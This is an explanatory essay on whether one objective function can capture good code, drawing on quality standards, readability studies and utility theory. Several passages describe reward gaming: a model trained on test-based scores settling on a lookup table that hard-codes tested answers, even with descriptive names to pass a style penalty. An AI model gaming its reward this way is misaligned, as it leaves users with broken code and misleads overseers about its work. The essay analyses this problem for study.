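# Whether an objective function can capture good code, and why complex goals are hard to specify

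## The question, and what people mean by good code

Developers who train AI systems to write software need an *objective function*, a rule that scores each possible output. Training adjusts the system to raise that score. For code, the score usually comes from *unit tests*, small programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and check the results. But people also want code that colleagues can read, that handles odd inputs, that keeps attackers out, and that someone can change next year without breaking it. It is an open question whether one score can capture all of these qualities, and what happens to the code if it captures only some of them.

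The *target* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the target, such as test results in place of good code. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a process searches for high scores. It is very low when the process picks the better of two attempts, and high when it picks the best of ten thousand or trains a model on the score for weeks.

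*Reinforcement learning* shapes much of how coding models behave. The model attempts a task many times, a scorer gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) describe the usual setup for code, in which a program earns a reward if it passes all of a task's tests and a penalty if it fails any. They point out that this reward has no term for maintainability, security, reliability or performance.

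### A parcel function

Suppose a delivery firm charges 5 for a parcel of up to 1 kg and 2 for each further kilogram or part of one. Two unit tests check that the function computing the charge returns 5 for a 1 kg parcel and 9 for a 3 kg parcel. Here are three ways to write the function in Python.

```python
# The lookup table
def charge(kg):
    return {1: 5, 3: 9}[kg]


# The tangled version
def charge(w):
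    c = 5
    x = w
    while True:
        if x > 1:
            x = x - 1
            c = c + 2
        else:
            if c >= 5:
                return c


# The clear version
import math

BASE_WEIGHT_KG = 1
BASE_CHARGE = 5
CHARGE_PER_EXTRA_KG = 2

def charge(weight_kg):
    extra_kg = max(0, math.ceil(weight_kg - BASE_WEIGHT_KG))
    return BASE_CHARGE + CHARGE_PER_EXTRA_KG * extra_kg
```

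A reviewer would immediately reject the lookup table because it contains only the two tested answers and crashes when given a 2 kg parcel.

The tangled version charges every parcel correctly, but a reviewer would still send it back. Readers have to trace the loop to learn that it counts kilograms, and the names `c`, `w` and `x` don't help. The condition `c >= 5` looks like a rule of the tariff, although it is always true. If the firm cut its basic charge to 4 and a programmer edited only the line `c = 5`, this condition would make the loop run forever for any parcel of 1 kg or less.

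A reviewer should accept the clear version. The tariff's three numbers are named and placed at the top, so the same price cut takes a one-character edit. A demanding reviewer might still ask why the function returns 5 for a weight of minus four.

All three versions pass both tests, so an objective that counts passed tests gives them the same score. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the training method that Robeyns and Aitchison used, the model writes a group of answers to one task, and the training compares each answer's reward with the group's average to decide which answers to make more likely. If the group consists of these three functions, every reward equals the average, so the reward does not move the model away from the lookup table.

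### Three questions

The question whether an objective function can capture good code breaks into three:

- **Existence.** Is there a function that ranks programs as good judges would?
- **Specification.** Can anyone write that function down, or train a model to compute it?
- **Survival.** Does the function go on ranking programs properly once a strong optimiser pursues it?

The parcel example shows why these questions, which people often confuse, should be kept separate. Existence is trivial for the three versions above, because we can give the clear version 3, the tangled version 2 and the lookup table 1. But those scores don't apply to the next function a model writes. Scoring that function requires a general rule, and finding one is the problem of specification. Suppose the rule adds up passed tests and subtracts a penalty for one-letter names and unexplained numbers. It correctly ranks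 the clear version first. But a model that trains against the rule for long enough may settle on a lookup table whose entries have descriptive names, such as `CHARGE_FOR_ONE_KG` and `CHARGE_FOR_THREE_KG`. The rule would then have failed on survival, even though it ranked the original three sensibly.

If no objective function captures good code, nobody can specify one. Showing that one exists would settle little else, and whether one exists depends on which qualities of the code the judges are assessing.

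### What good code includes

Software engineers have tried to list the components of software quality since the 1970s. In 1976, Barry Boehm and colleagues published a tree of characteristics with general utility at the top. General utility divides into how useful the software is as it stands, how easily people can maintain it, and how easily they can move it to another machine. Each of these divides again, until the tree reaches properties concrete enough to measure. In 1977, Jim McCall and colleagues, working for the US Air Force, proposed eleven factors, grouped by whether they apply to operating a program, revising it, or moving it to a new setting.

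The current international standard descends from this work. ISO (2023), in the second edition of ISO/IEC 25010, names nine characteristics of a software product:

- functional suitability: whether the functions meet the stated and implied needs of the intended users;
- performance efficiency: how much time, memory and other resources the product needs;
- compatibility: whether it can exchange information with other products and share an environment with them without harm;
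- interaction capability: how well users can exchange information with it through its interface;
- reliability: whether it keeps working, and recovers when something fails;
- security: how well it protects itself and its data against attack;
- maintainability: how easily people can understand, correct and extend it;
- flexibility: how well it adapts to new environments and larger loads;
- safety: whether it avoids endangering people, for example by failing into a harmless state and by warning of hazards.

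The 2023 edition changed the 2011 list by adding safety and replacing usability and portability with interaction capability and flexibility. According to ISO, which characteristics are worth specifying depends on the goals of the stakeholders, including developers, buyers, users and the public.

Researchers who measure the quality of AI-written code use a much shorter list. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving such code, adopts the ISO model but keeps only four characteristics: correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security. It drops others, such as compatibility and reliability, because researchers can rarely measure them on a single function or repository. More than half of the standard's list is therefore dropped before anyone chooses a formula, for convenience rather than lack of importance. Kadam also declines to merge the remaining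 four into one score.

One reason to be cautious about merging them is that they conflict, as security and functionality do. A program that does nothing is trivially secure, as Kadam notes. Dai and colleagues, whose work the review covers, found that techniques for making models write secure code often sacrifice functionality. Many of these techniques cut the base model's score for code that is both working and secure by more than 50%.

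Speed and clarity also conflict. A firm that prices millions of parcels an hour might compute every charge in advance and store the results, but its programmers would then have to reconstruct the tariff from a long table of numbers. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur observes in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers have to design, implement, test and describe each item of flexibility, though its usefulness depends on future events. The parcel function could read its tariff from a file, support several currencies and accept pounds as well as kilograms, but these additions make it worse if the firm never leaves its home market.

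How much each characteristic matters depends on the project. A clerk who wants to price forty parcels once and then delete the script loses nothing by using the tangled version. If all forty happen to weigh 1 kg or 3 kg, even the lookup table will do. In an infusion pump, similar arithmetic might use a patient's weight to calculate a dose. Safety then matters most, and a function that returns an answer for a weight of minus four without reporting an error is unacceptable, however readable it is. The pump needs explicit checks on every input, an alarm and a safe way to stop, but the same checks would be unnecessary in the clerk's script.

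People also differ in which qualities of code they put first. In a study that Kadam summarises, Sun and colleagues reviewed the research literature and ran workshops with industry practitioners. The literature concentrated on security, performance efficiency and maintainability, while the practitioners put maintainability and readability first. Two teams that agree on which qualities make code good may still rank them differently, and so want different objectives.

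### Naur's argument: value outside the text

The script and the pump differ in ways that nobody can see by reading the function. Naur's essay takes this idea much further. He argues that programmers should mainly aim to build an understanding of how the program handles some real-world matter, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary products. He calls this understanding a *theory*, in the sense used by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has the theory of something can do it, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

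Much of the argument is based on two cases from industry. In one, a group of programmers, A, had written a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form that a machine can run) that worked very well. Another group, B, wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group A gave them the annotated program text, extensive written design discussion and personal advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity, instead of using facilities already present in its structure. Group A spotted these problems instantly and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but a mass of shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

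Naur's other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked with it full time for years, beginning at the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated program text, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had full documentation and guidance, but regularly ran into problems that the first group solved easily.

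Naur concludes from such experience that a programmer's knowledge goes beyond the documents in at least three areas. The programmer can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world. The programmer can say why each part is as it is. When someone asks for a change, the programmer can see how it resembles what the program already does, and so where it belongs.

The last of these bears most directly on objective functions. There are usually many correct ways to implement a change in behaviour. Some extend the program's design naturally while others are patches, and on Naur's view only a person who has the theory can tell which are which. He says that simplicity and good structure "can only be understood in terms of the theory of the ...", because such words compare the actual text with other texts the programmers might have written, and those exist only in the programmers'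 understanding. Naur describes a program as dying when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program is then worth less, although its text hasn't changed. It may still run and produce useful results, and its death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

If Naur is right, a function that scores code from its text alone lacks an input it needs. Two parcel functions might differ only in that one (*guarded*) has the pump's elaborate input checks and the other (*bare*) does not. Good judges prefer *bare* in the clerk's script and *guarded* in the pump. To match them, a function *f* that takes only the text as input would need *f*(bare) > *f*(guarded) for the script and *f*(guarded) > *f*(bare) for the pump, which is impossible because *f* gives each text the same score in both places.

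The natural reply is to add the context as an input. A function *f*(text, context) can score *bare* higher for a throwaway script and *guarded* higher for a medical device without contradiction. The context could include the rest of the code, the requirements, the history of changes, the team's conventions and the design documents. The argument about *bare* and *guarded* therefore rules out a function of the text alone, but a function that also takes the context might still exist.

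Naur answers that the theory cannot, even in principle, be expressed as rules, because it depends on recognising similarities between situations, and people cannot state criteria for those similarities any more than they can for human faces, tunes or the taste of wine. Programs have since learned to recognise faces from examples, without anyone writing down the criteria. Naur's argument is still a good reason to doubt that anyone can write an objective for good structure. It is much weaker against an objective that a model learns, and it gives no reason to think such an objective cannot exist.

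The compiler case is harder to set aside, because group B had the kind of context that the reply proposes to supply, and it was not enough. But Naur says the documentation discussed at length the facilities that group B overlooked, so the problem may have been that capable readers failed to use written information, rather than that the information was never written down. Naur's two cases, which come from his own experience or that of people he had talked to, are too few to show how often each problem occurs. Where the information exists only in people's heads, a scorer would have to ask them for it, as group B did.

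### How far people agree

For a function to rank programs the way good judges would, the judges must also agree with each other, at least roughly. Most of the evidence on whether they do concerns readability, which is one ingredient of good code, and most of it goes back to a single experiment.

Buse and Weimer (2010), in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, asked 120 computer science students at the University of Virginia to rate 100 snippets of Java code from 1 (less readable) to 5 (more readable), which gave them 12,000 ratings. The snippets came from open-source projects and averaged 7.7 lines. The researchers deliberately left readability undefined to capture the students' own intuitions. They also removed as much context as they could to isolate the low-level features of the text, and so treated readability as the kind of function that Naur's argument calls into question.

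To measure agreement, Buse and Weimer compared each student's ratings with the average ratings of the whole group. The mean correlation was 0.56 (Pearson's *r*) or 0.55 (Spearman's ρ, which uses only the order of the snippets), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They concluded that people agree significantly on what readable code looks like, "but not to an overwhelming extent".

A correlation with the group's average overstates how well individual raters agree with each other, however, because averaging 120 people's ratings smooths out their quirks. Suppose for simplicity that every pair of students' ratings has the same correlation, ρ. Then the correlation *r* between one student's ratings and the average of *n* students' ratings obeys *r*² = (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. With *r* = 0.56 and *n* = 120, ρ is about 0.31, so two students picked at random agree only loosely. Yet by the standard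 formula for the reliability of averages, the mean ratings of two separate groups of 60 such students would correlate at about 0.96. R-bloggers' *Agreement between code readability ratings given by students*, a later analysis of the same ratings, likewise reports very little agreement between pairs of students but good agreement between rankings that combine everyone in the same year of study.

Agreement measured directly between raters is similar or lower. *Toward Reusable Science with Readable Code and Reproducibility* (2021) reports an average correlation between human raters of 0.23 (Pearson) or 0.20 (Spearman), neither statistically significant.

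Buse and Weimer's raters were students, 80 of them in first-year or second-year courses, so professionals might do better. Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, tested this on code written by ChatGPT. They first interviewed 15 Java developers, showing them three snippets at a time and asking what set one apart from the others. They drew twelve aspects of readability from the answers, including naming, nesting, a clear goal, and the use of named constants instead of "magic numbers", unexplained figures like those in the tangled parcel function. Then 390 Java programmers rated 120 snippets, about seven each, on the twelve aspects, and also said whether each snippet was readable. The researchers hoped the list would give the raters a shared understanding of "readable".

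Programmers' final verdicts on whether a snippet was readable showed little agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.14 overall, 0.04 among beginners, 0.10 among intermediate programmers and 0.16 among advanced ones. These figures may somewhat overstate the disagreement, because 93 of the 109 snippets with a clear majority verdict were judged readable. When most items get the same label, a statistic that corrects for chance can be low even though raters usually give the same answer. Even allowing for that, the results are weak support for the idea that programmers at large share one standard.

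The same research group then tried raters with more in common. In *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024), Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues had ten Java developers each rate the same 30 snippets from the earlier study. The developers all worked at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, and had worked on a shared codebase. This time their agreement on readability, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.78. Agreement was similar for structure (0.81) and nesting (0.80), lower for magic numbers (0.69) and naming (0.67), and close to zero (−0.03) for the visual balance of the code on the screen, a question the developers seem not to have understood.

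Part of the gap between 0.78 and 0.14 probably comes from the statistics, not from the developers' shared background. An intraclass correlation can describe either one rater or the average of the whole panel, and if 0.78 is for the average of ten developers, the figure for a single developer is only about 0.26. Sergeyuk and colleagues add that the many missing ratings in the larger survey may have lowered its result. Still, the explanation they favour, that people who work on the same code come to share conventions, is plausible, and it fits the reply to Naur that specifying the team makes the target better defined. The snippets did not come from the developers' own codebase, so the developers shared habits rather than the theory of a particular program.

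If readability depends on the reader, perhaps the objective should too. In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict individual people's ratings in two datasets, Buse and Weimer's and a later one in which nine students rated 200 Java methods. They first calculated the score of an ideal impersonal model, which always gives a snippet its most common label (readable, neutral or unreadable). On an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.53 on the nine-student dataset and 0.39 on Buse and Weimer's. No function that ignores who is reading can do better on these ratings. Some students gave one snippet in Buse and Weimer's dataset the top mark and others gave it the bottom mark, perhaps because some valued its brevity while others disliked its missing indentation and opaque names.

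Vitale and colleagues tested a way of taking the individual reader into account. They gave GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, three of a person's ratings and asked it to predict the rest. It did worse overall than an existing model that used measurable features of code and ignored who was reading it. Three examples are few, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the result shows little about what an objective tailored to each reader could achieve with more data.

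The ratings may also be part of the problem. The researchers drew 384 pairs of snippets from each dataset, with both snippets in a pair rated by the same person, and looked for any rational reason, even one they disagreed with, for the two ratings to differ or match. They found none in about 32% of the pairs from Buse and Weimer's data and 23% of the pairs from the other dataset. These assessments are also subjective, and the two assessors at first disagreed on 6% of the pairs in one dataset and 15% in the other. Experienced maintainers, like students, can be inconsistent in this way. When shown patches that their own projects had already merged, they have rejected some of them.

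Some of this disagreement comes from readers contradicting themselves, and some comes from lasting differences in taste. The errors from self-contradiction largely cancel in an average, and Vitale and colleagues also note that such noise hardly moves a snippet's mean score. A function that ranks snippets as the *average* reader would can therefore exist even though individual readers are inconsistent. Lasting differences in taste do not cancel in the same way. If half of a team likes terse code and the other half likes it spelled out, the average matches nobody's taste, and whoever writes the objective has to decide whose judgement it should follow.

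## Whether many qualities can be put on one scale

Suppose a designer has decided whose judgement an objective should follow. The question is then whether there is a function *u* that gives every program a real number, so that *u*(*p*) > *u*(*q*) whenever the judge ranks program *p* above *q*, and *u*(*p*) = *u*(*q*) whenever the judge finds them equally good.

A judge's ranking of programs can be put on one scale if it meets two conditions. It must be *complete*, meaning that for any two programs, the judge either prefers one or finds them equally good. It must also be *transitive*, so if *p* is at least as good as *q*, and *q* is at least as good as *r*, then *p* is at least as good as *r*.

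### Why a score exists, and why that helps little

A program is a finite string of characters from a finite alphabet, so one could in principle list all possible programs, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. The first program on the list gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and *u*(*p*) is the total weight of all the programs that the judge ranks below *p*.

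This score always matches the ranking. If the judge ranks *p* above *q*, then by transitivity every program below *q* is also below *p*. Since *q* is also below *p* but not below itself, *p* has the larger total. If the judge finds *p* and *q* equally good, the same programs lie below both, so their totals are equal. By completeness, these are the only cases. If the list contains only the three parcel functions, in the order lookup table, tangled version, clear version, their scores are 0, 1/2 and 3/4.

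Adding context as an input doesn't change the result, because the context is also a finite string once somebody has written it down.

But the construction requires the judge's ranking as an input. To compute *u*(*p*), a designer would have to know how the judge compares *p* with every program on an infinite list, and would then have little need for a score.

The proof also requires that the programs can be put in a list, which the points of a plane cannot. The *lexicographic* order on the plane works like a dictionary, comparing points by their first coordinate and using the second only to break ties. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function represents this order. If one did, for every real number *x* it would give (*x*, 1) a higher score than (*x*, 0), and some fraction would lie between the two scores. The gaps between scores never overlap for different values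 of *x*, so every real number would have a fraction of its own, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticises finance textbooks for overlooking such cases and treating completeness and transitivity as sufficient.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses lexicographic orders, which rank by one quality and use the next only to break ties, as an example of preferences that no *scalar*, or single number, can represent. This is true of two qualities that can each take any real value, but not of a list of programs. Suppose a task has 100 tests and a readability score runs from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Adding the number of passed tests to the readability score puts tests strictly first, because readability scores always differ by less than 1 and so can't make up for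 a failed test.

However, the bonus has to be smaller than the smallest step in the main score. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) scores an AI search system's answer from 0 to 1 and adds a bonus of up to 0.25 for good searching. A perfect answer always outranks a worthless one, but an answer that scores 0.7 with the full bonus outranks one that scores 0.9 without it.

### Designs that a judge cannot rank

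Many philosophers doubt that any two valuable things can be ranked as better, worse or equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from Joseph Raz, in which a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be.

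The same can happen with software. Suppose the delivery firm receives two designs for its pricing code. *Plain* is a short function with the tariff written into it. A programmer can check it in a minute, but office staff can't change the tariff. *Configurable* reads the tariff from a table that office staff can edit, but it has more code and more ways to fail. A maintainer finds neither better. Somebody then improves an error message in *plain*, producing *plain+*. The maintainer prefers *plain+* to *plain*, but still doesn't find it better than *configurable*.

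No score can match all these judgements. If *plain* and *configurable* get different scores, one of them counts as better. If they get the same score, *plain+* must score higher than *configurable*, because it scores higher than *plain*.

The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she concludes that such alternatives are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She also distinguishes this problem from the more familiar complaint that no common unit measures things as different as security and readability. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, she explains that things without a common unit may still be comparable. For example, giving money to Oxfam can be morally better than buying a new car, even if no unit measures the value of both. Similarly, a reviewer can rank a program with a serious security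 hole below one with a badly named variable, and the construction of *u* needs only the ranking.

Perhaps one of the designs is better and the maintainer lacks the information to see it. Chang answers this objection with a case where no information is missing. A person who has just tasted lemon sorbet and apple pie is the best judge of which tastes better to them now, and they can find neither better, even after whipped cream has improved the pie. The argument works less well for software, where much of a design's value depends on facts about the future. If the maintainer knew how often prices would change and who would be available to change them, the choice between *plain* and *configurable* might be easy.

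Other philosophers, including John Broome, think the problem is that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is. On this view, in borderline cases it is neither true nor false that one design is better, so a score that ranks *configurable* above *plain* is arbitrary but doesn't contradict any fact.

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue that comparative expressions in every natural language rule out incomparability. Some of their arguments use the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlson, 2024) rejects those arguments.

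Chang's fourth relation is also disputed. She argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity by imagining a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and she thinks a small difference in creativity cannot make comparable artists incomparable, so he must also be comparable with Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable with", just as a similar argument seems to prove that removing grains one at a time never destroys a heap.

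A designer can make progress without settling this dispute. Edward Szpilrajn published a proof in 1930 that any ranking with gaps but no cycles can be extended to a complete ranking that keeps all its preferences. So some score agrees with the maintainer wherever the maintainer has a preference. It could give *plain* 1, *plain+* 2 and *configurable* 3, or it could give *configurable* 0 instead. Either way, the maintainer never considers the highest-scoring design worse than another available design. That is enough to justify choosing it, according to a theory of choice that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Amartya Sen.

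Filling the gaps even prevents one kind of mistake. Suppose an AI agent may replace a design with any other that the maintainer doesn't consider worse. It could go from *plain+* to *configurable* and then to *plain*, losing the better error message through two permitted changes. An agent that must never lower a fixed score cannot do this, because *plain* scores lower than *plain+*.

The scoring introduces an unintended bias. If *configurable* scores 3, training will push a model towards configurable designs every time, even though the maintainer had no preference between the two.

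### Several maintainers

Even if each maintainer of a project can rank every design, their rankings may not combine into a single ranking. Suppose the firm also considers *service*, a separate pricing program that its other programs contact over the network. Three maintainers rank the designs as follows.

| Maintainer | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | plain | configurable | service |
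| Ben | configurable | service | plain |
| Carla | service | plain | configurable |

Ana and Carla prefer *plain* to *configurable*, Ana and Ben prefer *configurable* to *service*, and Ben and Carla prefer *service* to *plain*. No score can match all three majorities, because *plain* would have to score higher than *configurable*, *configurable* higher than *service*, and *service* higher than *plain*.

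Other voting rules avoid the cycle, but Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that they all have some defect of this general kind. His theorem concerns rules that turn the rankings of two or more people into one complete and transitive group ranking. If there are at least three options, no such rule meets all of these conditions:

- it works for every possible combination of individual rankings;
- if everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group;
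- the group's order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two;
- no single person's preferences always prevail.

A project can still have an objective if it gives up one of these conditions. Some software projects give up the last by letting a lead developer settle disagreements, as Python did with Guido van Rossum, its "benevolent dictator for life", until he stepped down in 2018. A team whose members think alike may not need the first condition. If everyone agrees on how to order the designs from simplest to most flexible, and each person likes a design less the further it is from their favourite, then majority voting among an odd number of people produces no cycles.

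Averaging people's marks, as studies of readability do, avoids the theorem by using more than rankings. But it assumes that everyone's marks mean the same thing. If Ana and Ben each give *plain* 4 and *configurable* 3, while Carla gives them 1 and 5, *configurable* wins with an average of 3.67 to 3. Carla's marks outweigh those of her two colleagues, perhaps because she feels more strongly or because she uses more of the scale.

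### When the reward is an average

So far, a score has only had to put programs in the right order. In reinforcement learning, the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter, because training raises the *expected* reward, which is the average over the answers a model might give, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose the lookup table scores 1, the tangled version 2 and the clear version 3. A model that always writes the tangled version averages 2. A model that writes the clear version half the time and the lookup table the other half also averages 2. If the clear version scores 10 instead, the order of the three programs stays the same, but the second model averages 5.5 and training favours it.

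A designer therefore needs a score that ranks gambles over programs, as well as the programs themselves. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when one exists. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the four conditions. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to gambles. The others are:

- **Independence.** If you prefer *A* to *B*, you also prefer a gamble that gives *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise to one that gives *B* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise.
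- **Continuity.** If *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* is at least as good as *C*, then there is some probability *p* at which you are indifferent between *B* and a gamble that gives *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise.

Preferences match the expected value of some score if and only if they meet all four conditions. The score is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

Someone who meets the theorem's four conditions has, in effect, created a common unit. Suppose a judge is indifferent between always getting the tangled version and a gamble with an 80% chance of the clear version and a 20% chance of the lookup table. The tangled version then scores 0.8 on a scale where the lookup table is 0 and the clear version is 1. Chang argues that expected utility theory fails where values lack a common unit. But a person who denies that any such unit exists has to reject one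 of the four conditions. The most likely one is completeness, since a maintainer may be unable to name any probability that would make them indifferent.

### Correctness always first

No reward has an expected value that follows a rule of always putting correctness first, because the rule violates continuity. Applied to models, the rule ranks whichever is more likely to write correct code higher, and considers other qualities only to break ties. Let *A* be correct code with a quality of 1.0, *B* correct code with a quality of 0.5, and *C* incorrect code. The rule ranks *A* above *B* and *B* above *C*. It also ranks *B* above any gamble between *A* and *C* that has any chance of producing *C*. If the chance is zero, the gamble is the same as *A*, which ranks above *B*. Continuity requires some probability that makes the gamble and *B* equally good, but no such probability exists.

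Adding a readability score of less than 1 to the number of passed tests puts tests strictly first when we compare individual programs. This method no longer works when outcomes are uncertain, even if only three are possible.

Some benchmarks combine weighted criteria with *gates*, which are criteria that set the whole score to zero if the code fails them. Suppose the score is zero for incorrect code and equals the code's quality otherwise. A model that always writes correct code with a quality of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.5. A model that writes correct code only 60% of the time, but with a quality of 1.0, has an expected score of 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6. Training on this score favours the second model, even though its code is wrong 40% of the time.

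The designer can reduce the problem by adding a fixed reward *b* for correctness to the reward for quality. The cautious model then has an expected reward of *b* + 0.5, while a risky model that is correct with probability *p* has an expected reward of *p*(*b* + 1). The cautious model's expected reward is higher when *b* is greater than (*p* − 0.5)/(1 − *p*).

| How often the risky model is correct | *b* must exceed |
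|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 9 |
| 99% | 49 |
| 99.9% | 499 |

The required payment grows without limit as the risky model approaches perfect reliability, so no fixed *b* puts correctness first in every case.

Probably no one wants the rule in this strict form, though. A team that followed it would accept permanently unreadable code to cut the chance of an error from one in a billion to one in two billion. With a finite *b*, the team has to decide how much reliability is worth. The value of *b* could be small for a clerk's script and very large for an infusion pump.

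A gate also works better when a process chooses among finished programs with known test results, because every passing program with some quality outranks every failing one. If the score instead averages test results and quality, high quality can make up for failures.

Minimum standards cause a similar problem. Suppose a team wants the most readable code possible, provided that at least 90% of programs are correct. Model *A* is always correct and has a readability of 0.5. Model *B* is correct 80% of the time and has a readability of 0.9. The team prefers *A*, because *B* misses the standard. Now suppose the team uses *A* or *B* for only half of its tasks and sends the other half to a third model, *C*, which is always correct and has a readability of 0.3. *B* and *C* together are correct 90% of the time and average 0.6 for readability, while *A* and *C* average only 0.4. The team now prefers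 the combination with *B*. Mixing in the same third model has reversed its preference, which violates independence.

Bowling and colleagues show with a small example of their own that goals with such constraints can break both independence and continuity. The team's standard is easy to understand, but no reward for individual programs has an expected value that reproduces it.

### What weighted sums miss

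Designers often combine several qualities by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. This method can rule out good compromises no matter which weights they choose. Suppose three designs score as follows out of 10 for readability and speed.

| Design | Readability | Speed | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 10 | 0 | 10*r* | 0 |
| Fast | 0 | 10 | 10*s* | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4*r* + 4*s* | 16 |

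Here *r* and *s* are the weights, which are nonnegative and not both zero. The larger of 10*r* and 10*s* is at least their average, 5*r* + 5*s*, which is always more than 4*r* + 4*s*. The balanced design therefore never gets the highest score, even though neither of the other designs beats it on both qualities. An engineer who needs code that is tolerably readable and tolerably fast would still choose it.

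Vamplew and colleagues mention this limit in their case against scalar rewards. Economists say a design is on the *Pareto front* if no alternative is better on one quality without being worse on another. Where the front curves inwards, as it does at the balanced design, no set of weights gives those designs the highest score.

But this is an argument only against adding the scores, since other formulas also produce a single number. Multiplying the two scores gives the balanced design 16 and the others 0. Taking the lower of the two scores gives 4, 0 and 0. With such formulas, a serious weakness in one quality can spoil the whole. The designer still has to decide how the scales compare, because the lower of two scores means little unless a 4 for readability is about as good as a 4 for speed.

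When a model's designs vary by chance, its score also depends on whether the designer applies the formula before or after averaging. A model that writes the readable design half the time and the fast one the other half averages 5 on both qualities, higher than the balanced design's 4 and 4, but every program it writes is either unreadable or slow. It gets 5 if the designer averages each quality and then takes the lower figure, but 0 if the designer takes the lower score for each program and then averages. People use one program at a time, so it usually makes sense to apply the formula to each program before averaging.

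### The reward hypothesis

These problems are part of a wider dispute about reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single reward that an agent receives over time. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes a different claim, that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as "subserving the maximisation of reward". Sutton's hypothesis is the one that matters for specifying a goal, because a model might become highly capable by pursuing a single reward even if no reward captured good code.

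Vamplew and colleagues replied to Silver and colleagues that agents should receive a *vector* reward, a list with a separate number for each objective. One of their reasons is that priorities can change. Suppose a team trains a coding model on the sum of readability and speed, then decides that speed matters more. The sum doesn't show how much of each reward came from speed. An agent that receives both numbers can learn about several possible trade-offs during training and switch quickly when the team's priorities change. This is a good reason to record qualities separately, but the agent still needs a rule for comparing lists when it must choose between a more readable program and a faster one.

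The dispute is also about how much the reward can take into account. A *Markov* reward depends only on the agent's latest situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some tasks no such reward exists, and gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a given task has one and construct it if so.

One type of counterexample translates easily into code. Suppose an agent writes two files and may separate the words in variable names with underscores or capital letters, as long as it uses the same style in both. A Markov reward scores the second file without regard to the first. It therefore can't rank both consistent choices above a mixture, because underscores would have to score higher than capitals in the second file and capitals would also have to score higher than underscores there.

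Bowling and colleagues identify exactly what such goals violate. To the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern they add a fifth, which concerns *histories*, the sequences of what an agent observes and does. Putting the same step *t* in front of two histories must multiply the difference in value between them by a factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1. The value *u* of a history that starts with *t* and continues with *h* is then

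*u*(*t*, *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*),

where *r*(*t*) is the reward for the step. Under their interpretation of Sutton's hypothesis, it holds for Markov rewards if and only if preferences meet all five conditions. An early step may shrink the difference between two continuations or remove it, but must not reverse it. The naming rule fails because the style of the first file determines which style is better in the second.

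Preferences that meet only the original four conditions still have a reward, but computing it may require the whole history. This is not a serious problem for much code generation, because when a model submits a finished program and gets one reward for it, the scorer can read both files together and check that their names match. The fifth condition matters more for agents that earn rewards as they work, but a designer can often meet it by adding the relevant facts, such as the naming style so far, to the information used to compute the reward.

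The objection about multiple objectives is harder to answer. Bowling and colleagues accept that vector rewards can express goals that no scalar reward can, but point out that any such goal breaks at least one of their conditions. The disagreement is mainly about whether the goals or the conditions are at fault. Breaking transitivity looks like a mistake, since a judge who prefers *plain* to *configurable*, *configurable* to *service* and *service* to *plain* has no best design. But wanting 90% of programs to be correct looks like an ordinary engineering goal, even though it breaks independence.

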